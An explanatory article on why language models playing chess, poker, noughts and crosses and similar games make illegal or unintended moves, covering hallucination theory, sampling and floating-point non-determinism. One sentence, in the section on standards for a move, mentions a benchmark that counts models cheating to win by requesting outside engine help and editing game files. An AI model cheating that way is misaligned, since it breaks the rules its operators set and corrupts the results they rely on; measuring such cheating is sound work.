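# Hallucination and non-determinism in language models that play games, and whether their moves follow an intended policy

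## How a language model chooses a move, and what it means to follow a policy

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can also play games such as chess and poker, because text can describe the state of the game and the model can reply with a move. Researchers have models play games mostly to compare the models, because a game has fixed rules and a result that nobody has to judge. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models from five companies play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles.

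A model that plays a game usually has some instruction about how to play, which may be as loose as "play to win" or as exact as "block whenever the opponent is about to complete a line". The model can still break the rules, ignore the instruction, or play different moves from the same position on different runs. Researchers have offered four explanations: the model's output rests on mistakes about the game; generating the text involves chance; the model works out the right move and then plays another; or the instruction calls for random choice and the model cannot choose at random. Judging these explanations requires knowing how the model gets from a position to a move and what counts as following the instruction.

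### State, action and policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, whose standard textbook is *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). The *state*, s, is the situation in the game at the moment of choice, such as the position on a board. An *action*, a, is something the player can do there, and A(s) stands for the set of actions that the rules permit in state s. An illegal move is an attempt at something outside A(s). A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes that follows the textbook, gives the usual notation:

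$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s), \qquad \sum_{a \in A(s)} \pi(a \mid s) = 1.$$

π(a|s) is the probability that the player takes action a when the state is s. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy more narrowly, as a map from each state to one action. This is the special case where π puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. Under a *mixed policy*, the player chooses at random among several actions with set probabilities.

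In noughts and crosses, a board diagram contains the full state, meaning everything relevant to the next move. A chess diagram omits part of the state, because the right to castle and the rule on repeated positions depend on what happened earlier. A poker player never sees the full state, so a poker policy can depend only on the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.

When someone instructs a model, the *intended policy* is the one they tell it to follow. The policy the model actually follows may differ, and an observer can only infer it from the model's moves. A *departure* is an action, or a long-run frequency of actions, that the intended policy does not allow. The intended policy need not be a good one. If a parent tells a model to let a child win, the intended policy is to lose, and a model that plays to win has departed from it.

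### From the position to the move

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so something else has to connect it to the game. According to *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024), a model that plays needs a description of the current state and a way to convert its tokens into input that the game accepts. The program that provides both is the *harness*. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the language model and the harness together as the system that acts.

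The chess harness of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues is typical. On each turn it sends the model the position in a one-line notation and every move so far, but not a list of legal moves, and requests one move in standard chess notation. It accepts small variations, such as a missing sign for check. If the reply contains an illegal move, the harness responds only that the move is invalid. The model can try again up to three times and loses the game after a fourth failure. Their poker harness is more lenient, and after a second illegal action in a row it checks for the model, or folds if the model faces a bet.

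Other harnesses give the model more help, such as a list of valid moves. The original chess prompt in *AutoHarness* (2026) included such a list, which the researchers removed for their own test. Both versions of the prompt describe the same position, but a model with the list can avoid illegal moves by copying from it, while a model without the list has to work out from the position which moves are legal.

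Inside the model, text is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model output, writes it out with the temperature included; with T for temperature it reads

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

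*Temperature* flattens or sharpens these probabilities before the program draws a token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.867, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.506. As T grows without limit, all tokens approach equal probability. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so if the wrong token has the highest score, lowering the temperature makes it more likely.

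After drawing a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this loop, which continues until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. It also lists common restrictions on the draw: top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed p. Published game studies often don't report these settings or don't fix them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, for instance, used each provider's defaults.

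So the model assigns probabilities to tokens, while a policy assigns them to actions, and the two do not line up one to one. "5", "centre" and "I'll take the middle square" are three texts and one move. To get the probability of an action, one has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that the harness would read as that action. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, give the formula, here in slightly simplified form:

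$$\pi_M(a \mid s) = \sum_{v:\ \mathrm{read}(v)=a} \ \prod_k q(v_k \mid C(s), v_{<k}).$$

C(s) is the prompt that the harness builds from the state, v is a complete reply, and q is the model's probability for the k-th token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product gives the probability of one reply, and the sum adds the probabilities of all replies that mean a. Fujikawa and colleagues use a decoder that sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest, so all the probability goes to well-formed actions. Without that constraint, some probability goes to replies that the harness cannot read as an action.

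Greedy decoding can miss the most probable action, because an action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that name it. Suppose a model writes "5", which names the centre, with probability 0.40, and "1" and "top left", which both name the same corner, with probability 0.30 each. The corner is the more probable action, at 0.60. But if each reply is a single token, greedy decoding always plays the centre, because "5" is the most probable text.

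For a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of working before it answers, the sum runs over every possible chain that ends in the move. Nobody can enumerate these chains, so researchers instead run the same prompt many times and count how often each move appears. These counts depend on the harness as well as the model, because rewording the prompt changes C(s) and using a more forgiving parser changes read(v).

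### Hallucination and non-determinism

Gallotta and colleagues describe hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", without specifying what the statements are false about. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates *factuality* hallucinations, which diverge from known facts about the world, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the input. Saying that a bishop moves along ranks and files is a factuality hallucination, because it is wrong about chess whatever the prompt contains. Saying that square 2 is free when the prompt shows a nought there is a faithfulness hallucination.

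This division is hard to apply when a prompt changes a game's rules. Suppose a prompt describes a version of noughts and crosses in which three in a row loses. A reply that treats three in a row as a win is correct for the ordinary game but contradicts the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the factuality–faithfulness split counts a factually correct output as faithful even when it contradicts the input. A newer pair of definitions, from *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), depends instead on whether the output should have been supported by information in the prompt or by knowledge the model should have learned in training. This distinction seems better suited to games, since the prompt can change the rules and its version then takes precedence.

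Hallucination can also be defined too broadly. The 2025 survey counts a violation of the user's instructions as a faithfulness hallucination. Under that definition, every departure from an intended policy is a hallucination, so saying that hallucinations *cause* departures explains nothing. The causal claim stays testable if a hallucination in a game is defined more narrowly, as a false statement about the rules, the state or the available actions. A move is not a statement, so an illegal move alone does not show whether the model hallucinated. A model that plays on an occupied square may have described the board falsely, or it may have described the board correctly and then named the wrong square.

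*Non-determinism* means different outputs from the same input. The obvious source is sampling, since a program that draws tokens at random will sometimes pick one that isn't the most probable, but small numerical differences in how the computer runs the model can also change the output. A model's text can vary even when its moves don't, as when ten runs produce ten different explanations and the same move. Consistent moves are not evidence that a model follows the policy, since it can make the same forbidden move every time.

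### One position in noughts and crosses

Take a model that plays crosses under the instruction "win if you can, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre". It is the model's turn, and the numbers mark the empty squares:

```
 O | O | 3
 4 | 5 | X
 X | 8 | 9
```

Crosses cannot win on this move, because the two crosses are not on the same line. Noughts threaten to complete the top row, so the intended policy puts probability 1 on square 3. The centre is free, but the model is instructed to take it only when there is nothing to block. Suppose the model behaves as follows over many runs.

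| Outcome | Probability | Legal? | Intended? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays square 3 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Follows the policy |
| Plays 4, 5, 8 or 9 | 0.06 | Yes | No | Legal departure |
| Plays 1, 2, 6 or 7 | 0.03 | No | No | Illegal move, and so also a departure |
| Gives an unreadable reply | 0.01 | No action | No | Format failure; the harness decides what follows |

The model makes a legal move 96% of the time and the intended move, a block, 90% of the time. A referee who checks only the rules will catch the illegal moves and unreadable replies but miss the largest category of error, legal moves to the wrong square. Retries do not help with these moves either, because only invalid replies trigger a retry. If the harness asks again after every invalid reply, and the model answers each time with the same probabilities, the share of blocks among the moves that reach the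 board rises to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%. The other 6% are still moves to the wrong square.

The table doesn't show what caused the 6%. It might come from errors about where the noughts are, a bad token drawn by chance, or correct working followed by an answer that doesn't match it. A move to the centre might also come from reading the instruction in the wrong order.

The instruction also has gaps, as one-sentence rules often do. It does not determine a move when noughts threaten two lines at once, or when there is no win or block available and the centre is already taken. A policy has to cover every state, so anyone counting departures from the instruction must first decide whether to accept any legal move in these states or exclude them from the test.

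### Three standards for a move

Legality is the weakest standard a move can meet, and a harness can enforce it completely. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small language models on a new strategy game. When the models answered in free text, 2,966 of one model's 3,026 decisions were malformed or illegal, as were 2,983 of the other's 3,032. Restricting the models to legal moves eliminated the invalid ones, but the models still lost every game to a priority list a few lines long and most of their games to a player that picked legal moves at random. These results measure playing strength, and a weak player may still follow its intended policy. They do show, however, that a perfect legality score gives almost no information about how a model chooses among its legal moves.

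A stricter standard is whether the move is the one intended. Checking this requires an exact instruction, and many instructions are not exact enough. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prompt their poker model to default to a game-theoretic optimal strategy and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. They had good reason to state an objective, since a model without one could reasonably play to protect its chips. But because the prompt permits deviation, an unusual bet could be either a mistake or a permitted exploitation, and the bet alone is not enough to tell which. Deliberate cheating to win differs from error under any of these standards. *CheatBench* (2026) measures such cheating by counting actions such as requests for outside engine help and edits to the game files.

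Mixed policies need a third standard, based on how often the model makes each move over many moves. Suppose the intended policy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option with probability 1/3. Any single throw of rock is both legal and allowed by the policy, so only a long record can show that the model throws rock half the time.

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. For an intended policy π and a model's actual policy π_M in state s, it is

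$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_M) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_M(a \mid s)|,$$

where the sum includes illegal moves and unreadable replies as extra outcomes with intended probability zero. The distance is 0 when the two agree completely and 1 when they never overlap. A model that throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is at a distance of ½(0.167 + 0.033 + 0.133), or about 0.17, from the intended thirds. In the noughts-and-crosses position the distance is ½(0.10 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.10, which is simply the probability of not playing the intended move. Where the policy names one action, then, the third standard reduces to the second.

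The total variation distance also limits how much a player's average score can fall when it departs from the intended policy. Fujikawa and colleagues prove that if a quantity lies between L and U, its average under two distributions differs by at most (U − L) times the total variation distance. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the rock-heavy player averages at most about 0.33 points a throw less than it would under the intended policy. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it averages 0.30 points less, because it loses with rock half the time and wins with scissors a fifth of the time.

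When the probabilities come from counts, a small measured distance from the policy may be due to chance. A fair player who throws thirty times might easily produce 12, 10 and 8, which is a distance of 0.07 from equal thirds. The measured distance can also be zero when the player is not following the policy. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in strict order makes each throw a third of the time, but any opponent who notices the cycle will win every throw. Treating the previous throws as part of the state makes the cycle measurable. In each such state, the player always makes one particular throw, while the policy gives each throw a probability of 1/3, so the distance is 2/3.

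## The view that bad moves come from false beliefs about the game

On this view, a model that appears to depart from its instruction is often following it correctly but is wrong about the board. In the earlier noughts-and-crosses position, noughts hold squares 1 and 2, and the instruction requires a block on square 3. If the model misplaces the nought on square 2 and has it on square 4, then noughts threaten nothing, crosses still cannot win, and the instruction leads the model to play the centre, square 5. An observer looking at the real board records a departure, although the model applied every clause of the instruction correctly.

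Here s is the real state and ŝ is the state that the model's choice assumes. On this view, the model plays π(a|ŝ) when it should play π(a|s). Calling ŝ a "belief" is shorthand and doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Researchers mostly infer ŝ from what a model writes about the game, though some look for it in the model's internal activations. A false belief about a rule has the same effect. For example, a model that misses the line in the prompt saying that three in a row loses will play moves that would be good if three in a row won.

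This view explains why a bad move so often comes with a sensible-looking reason. It also explains illegal moves, since a player who has forgotten a pawn may think a rook can move through its square. The view makes a testable prediction, that correcting ŝ should remove the departures. But it does not yet explain why a model would fill in a false board when it could say that it has lost track.

### From recognising valid text to generating it

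The most developed answer comes from a general theory of hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training produces false statements and that later training fails to remove them because of how developers score models.

They start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They generously assume that the training text, which follows a distribution p, contains no errors. The model learns its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

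Next they set a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The task is to label each one. Any language model can do this if one reads off the probability it gives to a text x and labels x valid when p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of items that this procedure labels wrongly. Then

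$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

So a model that cannot tell valid texts from errors will generate errors. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of training text that falls there. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after the first stage of training, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

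To derive the bound, suppose the procedure accepts a fraction f of the errors and rejects a fraction r of the valid training text. Each accepted error has probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors with a total probability of at least f. The model must also place a total probability within δ of r on texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are |V| of them and each holds at most 1/|E|. The rest is on errors. Since f + r is twice the misclassification rate, adding the two error probabilities gives the formula.

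To check the bound, suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, must name a date, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects them all, including the right one. It is wrong on every valid item and right on every error, so err_iiv is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

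A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model's δ is large, since it puts far more probability on that reply than the training text does. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

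### Rare facts and poor models

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model has to guess any birthday it didn't see in training. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much a model has missed by counting *singletons*, the questions that the training data answer exactly once. This follows Alan Turing's reasoning that if many items in a sample have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model is more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in a single obituary than if it appears many times, as Einstein's does.

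The full theorem subtracts correction terms from the singleton rate, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.12 at a million examples and 0.015 at a hundred million, so the 20% figure applies to very large training sets. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) analyzes that version and distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the stronger claim that its hallucination rate is close to the probability of the facts it has never seen.

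Unlike a birthday, a chess position is usually in the prompt, either directly or as the moves that produce it, so the model does not need to have seen it before. A second cause in the theory, which Kalai and colleagues call *poor models*, seems closer to what goes wrong in games. In this case, the information is available but the model cannot use it properly. Their extreme example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time if the two cases are equally common.

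Their modern example is counting letters. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. One-line chess notation could create a similar problem, because a single digit stands for a run of empty squares and the model has to unpack the string to locate a piece.

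### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring.

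Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is c, answering scores on average

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

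None of this work is about games, so applying it to them is an inference. A player has to move on its turn, and in a harness that allows three retries, answering "I don't know" would presumably just use up an attempt. A model that has lost track of the board therefore does better to name a plausible move, however unsure it is. The threshold rule cannot help, because it relies on a safe option worth zero points, which the game doesn't have. A harness can offer a substitute for abstaining by letting the model look up the board or the legal moves before it commits to a move. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not cure hallucination in general, since a model still gains by guessing when the search fails, and search may not help with a miscalculation.

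### Lost pieces and impossible positions

Language models often make false statements about the board when they explain chess moves. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models a position and a move and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. They then split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and had a judge model check the claims with chess software. Without tools, the share of checkable claims that were false ranged from 10.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 55.5% (Qwen3-8B). Errors were particularly common in tactical variations and long sequences of moves, where a model has to keep track of a changing board that it isn't shown. When GPT-5.4 could query the board and a chess engine, its rate of false claims fell from 22.0% to 9.2%.

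Models' memory for the board alone is also weak. *ChessArena* (2025) includes a blindfold mode, in which models have to reconstruct the position for themselves. Models that answered without reasoning first could barely do this, and among the reasoning models only OpenAI's o3 did satisfactorily. These are 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (first released in December 2025 and since revised), Hu, Cao and colleagues tested the opposite ability, whether a model notices that a position cannot exist. They used a program to generate 500 illegal positions. Some had two white kings, and others had no black king, a white pawn on the first rank, or ranks 2 to 7 filled with pawns. They told each model to check the position and, if it was illegal, to leave the score blank and describe the violation. Any numerical score counted as a failure.

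| Model | Share of positions rejected | Positions given a score | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 104 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 89 | 41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 222 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 279 | 0 |

A model that scores an illegal position may have read every piece correctly but not checked whether the position was legal, so these failures don't necessarily come from false beliefs. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one that reasoned before answering, and Hu and colleagues could not rule out that a provider's filter rejected some positions before the model saw them.

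Another part of the same study is better evidence for the false-belief view. Hu and colleagues took 500 legal positions without pawns and rotated each board by 180 degrees. This leaves the value of the position essentially unchanged, and every rotated position was legal, with exactly one king of each colour. Across 3,000 requests, the six models left the score blank 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of those cases they called the position illegal or impossible. In 818 answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote "Illegal position: White has two kings (on d1 and e1)".

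The prompt requires a blank score for a board with two white kings, so these answers fit the pattern of models responding correctly to a board that doesn't exist. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had mostly seen the notation with Black's pieces first and White's last, and misread it when the rotation reversed that order. The positions were odd because the program had played random moves and then removed the pawns, but the models left only 355 scores blank for the same positions before rotation. Five of the six models answered without first writing out any reasoning, so they may have mentioned two kings to justify a blank score that had some other cause.

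Unlike the commentary test and the tests with illegal and rotated positions, *LLM CHESS* (2025) required models to choose moves, in full games where they could request a list of the legal ones. Some models requested the list and then chose a move that was not on it. The researchers attributed this to hallucination, which is possible, but a model that has the list has little need of beliefs about what is legal. Of the mistakes in those games, 62.1% were replies that the program could not read as an action, which had nothing to do with chess, and 37.9% were illegal moves.

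### A suspect who invents alibis

In a detective game, the moves are what characters say, so false statements are easier to count but harder to define. Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, had 33 people each play two 20-minute sessions interrogating a kidnapping suspect played by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. In one version, a single model received the whole story in its prompt and improvised. In the other, a program kept the facts in a tree of clues and controlled which clue the model could reveal.

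The suspect is supposed to lie, so Rahmati and Zhao could not count every falsehood as an error. They counted a reply as a critical hallucination if it contradicted the written story, invented a clue that the player could never investigate, or dropped the character altogether. Harmless inventions, such as a childhood memory, did not count. Critical hallucinations made up 17.80% of the plain model's replies, compared with 6.27% for the version with the clue tree. More than half of the plain model's errors were invented alibis, such as a stop at a 24-hour depot that does not exist in the story.

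The plain model also acted sensibly on a false premise. One player made up a GPS device and told the model that the police could track it. The suspect accepted this and confessed, which is fairly reasonable for a cornered suspect if the tracker is real. Ten of the 33 players got a confession from the plain model before they had seen the full story, and none did so in the other version.

However, the 17.80% figure cannot show that false beliefs *cause* departures from the author's script. In this game a statement is the action, so a hallucinated alibi is itself a departure. Inventing a depot also differs from misreading a board, because the prompt asked for deception without supplying every lie, and the model invented a detail that the game could not support.

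### Writing the state down

The most direct test of this view is to correct the model's beliefs about the game and see whether its moves improve. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Three copies of a model worked together to find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Each bomb needed wire cutters of particular colours in the right order, and each player carried only two colours and saw only its own room. The players could send one another messages, but their prompts kept only the rules and the previous two rounds.

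Teams running GPT-4 sometimes looked for bombs they had already defused, or announced a bomb's colour sequence without having inspected it. Li and colleagues attributed these errors to missing history. In a second condition, they had each player keep a written summary of what it knew, such as room contents and bomb sequences, and update it every round. The share of valid actions rose from 71.8% to 86.1%, cutting invalid actions by about half. Teams defused every bomb in both conditions, but the average number of rounds fell from 28.3 to 12.3 with the summaries. Players' accuracy on questions about their own knowledge also rose, from 80.0% to 97.2%, as the false-belief view would predict.

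The result is suggestive, but it rests on only three trials per condition and a model that is now outdated. The 50.7% may also reflect improvement on more than one kind of failure. Li and colleagues distinguish hallucination about the state from overlooking rules that are still in the prompt, as when the model tries to enter a room that isn't adjacent or use a tool it doesn't have. They class those attempts as invalid actions, but describe a search for a defused bomb as valid but useless. The summary probably helped with both failures, since it repeated important facts close to the point where the model had to choose. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reminding the model of information already in its prompt.

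### When false text does no harm

A false belief changes the move only if the intended policy gives different moves for s and ŝ. Suppose the model in the noughts-and-crosses position believes the lower cross is on square 8 instead of square 7. Noughts still threaten the top row, and the instruction still leads to square 3. Counting false statements can therefore overstate how many departures from the policy they cause.

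In a related task, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found no significant correlation between hallucination in GPT-4's explanations and the accuracy of its predictions. They gave GPT-4 information about an agent moving through a simulated search-and-rescue site, asked it to explain the agent's latest action and predict the next one, and checked the answers by hand. In one condition, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy and goal correctly in all 20 cases but predicted the next action correctly in only 40% of them, because it had information about the agent's current goal but not the next one.

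This setting differs from playing a game because GPT-4 was predicting another agent's action, so a wrong answer did not change the world it had to reason about next. A player who misplaces a piece may carry the mistake through the rest of the game. The hallucination count also covered the whole explanation, including details irrelevant to the next action. With 20 cases per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

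The chess commentary studied by Hebbar and colleagues supports the same conclusion, with similar reservations. They also checked whether each explanation recognised a bad move as bad, and scored this from 0 to 100 by combining how many bad moves a model caught with how often its criticism was right. Without tools, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 and Qwen3-32B scored 40.9, although the smaller open models made false claims about twice as often as GPT-5.4. Some of that gap may only reflect how readily each model criticises. A cleaner test would have a model write down the full board before every move, then compare the move with what the intended policy requires on that written board. If the two agree but the written board is wrong, the false belief explains the departure from the policy. If the written board is right and the move is still wrong, the departure must have another cause.

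## The view that unreliable play comes from randomness in producing the output

The false-belief view does not easily explain a model that, given the same prompt ten times, blocks its opponent on nine runs and plays elsewhere on the tenth. The model can evidently find the block. It might hold a false belief on the tenth run, but only the process of generating the text differs between runs, so that process would have to explain why the belief appears only then. If the process is at fault, engineers can remove the unreliability without making the model any better at the game.

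Even a little randomness in each move adds up over a game. Suppose a model plays the intended move with probability 99% at every turn. If the turns are independent, it plays every intended move in a 40-turn game only 67% of the time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, make the same calculation for a chatbot that takes four decisions in a row. If each decision is 95% stable, all four are stable only about 81% of the time. In the game example, the intended move is by far the most probable one in every position, so always playing the most probable move would eliminate the failures.

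A model's output can change between runs because the program draws tokens at random, because rounding errors differ from run to run, or because the provider has changed the model or its settings. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Random draws and seeds

When the temperature is above zero, the program computes its draws from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The draws are therefore not truly random, and in principle a researcher can replay a game exactly by reusing the seed.

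SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has a mode that does this. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the program uses the seed to compute a random number g_i for each token, following a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

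$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right).$$

Over many seeds, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability given by the softmax formula. With a fixed seed, it picks the same token every time, as long as the scores z_i don't change. On an ordinary server the scores often vary between runs, which is also why setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical output.

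### How rounding changes a move at temperature zero

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

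$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that it is lost to rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The same post adds eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers.

Language models usually run in less precise formats than the one in this example. A common one, bfloat16, keeps two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to about 1.0078, the next number the format can store. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

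The order of addition changes because of how servers divide the work. Running a model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work in parallel, and a small program called a *kernel* divides the sums among them. To save time, the server groups requests from several users into a *batch*. With a large batch, the kernel can give each core complete sums to work on. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, have several cores add the pieces, and combine the subtotals. One user's request might therefore involve the sum ((a + b) + c) + d when the server is busy and (a + b) + (c + d) when it is quiet. The user can't control this, because the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests.

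The resulting differences are small, so a token with a 90% probability will normally remain the most likely, but the order can change when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies therefore continued with different words, and the model computed every later token from a different text.

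If a model replies with only a move, rounding can therefore change that move only when two moves are almost equally probable. A reasoning model is much more vulnerable to rounding, because the near-tie can be between two harmless words thousands of tokens before the move, and the reasoning that follows the changed word may lead to a different move.

### Thread order or batch size

An older explanation also involves rounding, but attributes differences between runs to cores finishing in an unpredictable order. In this account, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is done, so two runs of the same calculation on the same data can round differently. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that he had believed it "like many others".

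Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. The company multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time, even though many cores were working at once. Some kernels add results in the order they arrive, but the company says text generation almost never uses them, because programmers have found efficient ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order. A server that received the same set of requests twice would therefore return the same replies. The replies look random to each user only because the other users' requests keep changing.

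To test this, the company sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model: "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The 1,000 replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common text appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". (Both are true, so the variation at this point had nothing to do with error.)

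The company then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, though it comes from a single prompt. LMSYS ran a similar check on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials for each of several kinds of prompt. One kind produced 18 different replies in the ordinary mode, but every kind produced only one with batch-invariant kernels.

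Two earlier findings also fit this explanation. Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs, without the techniques that servers use to combine requests, and its output was deterministic. If the order in which cores finish were the main cause, the output should have varied even without other users' requests. Yuan and colleagues give the older explanation, but their experiments don't test it, because they compared runs on different hardware and with different batch sizes rather than repeating identical runs.

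### How much the answers change

Atil and colleagues measured how often the wording and the answer in a model's reply changed between runs. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and ran each set ten times with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave identical replies in all ten runs on only 36.8% of the questions, but it chose the same answer in all ten on 99.6%. On college mathematics, there was no question on which it gave identical replies in all ten runs, and it chose the same answer every time on only half the questions. Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15% between a model's best and worst runs.

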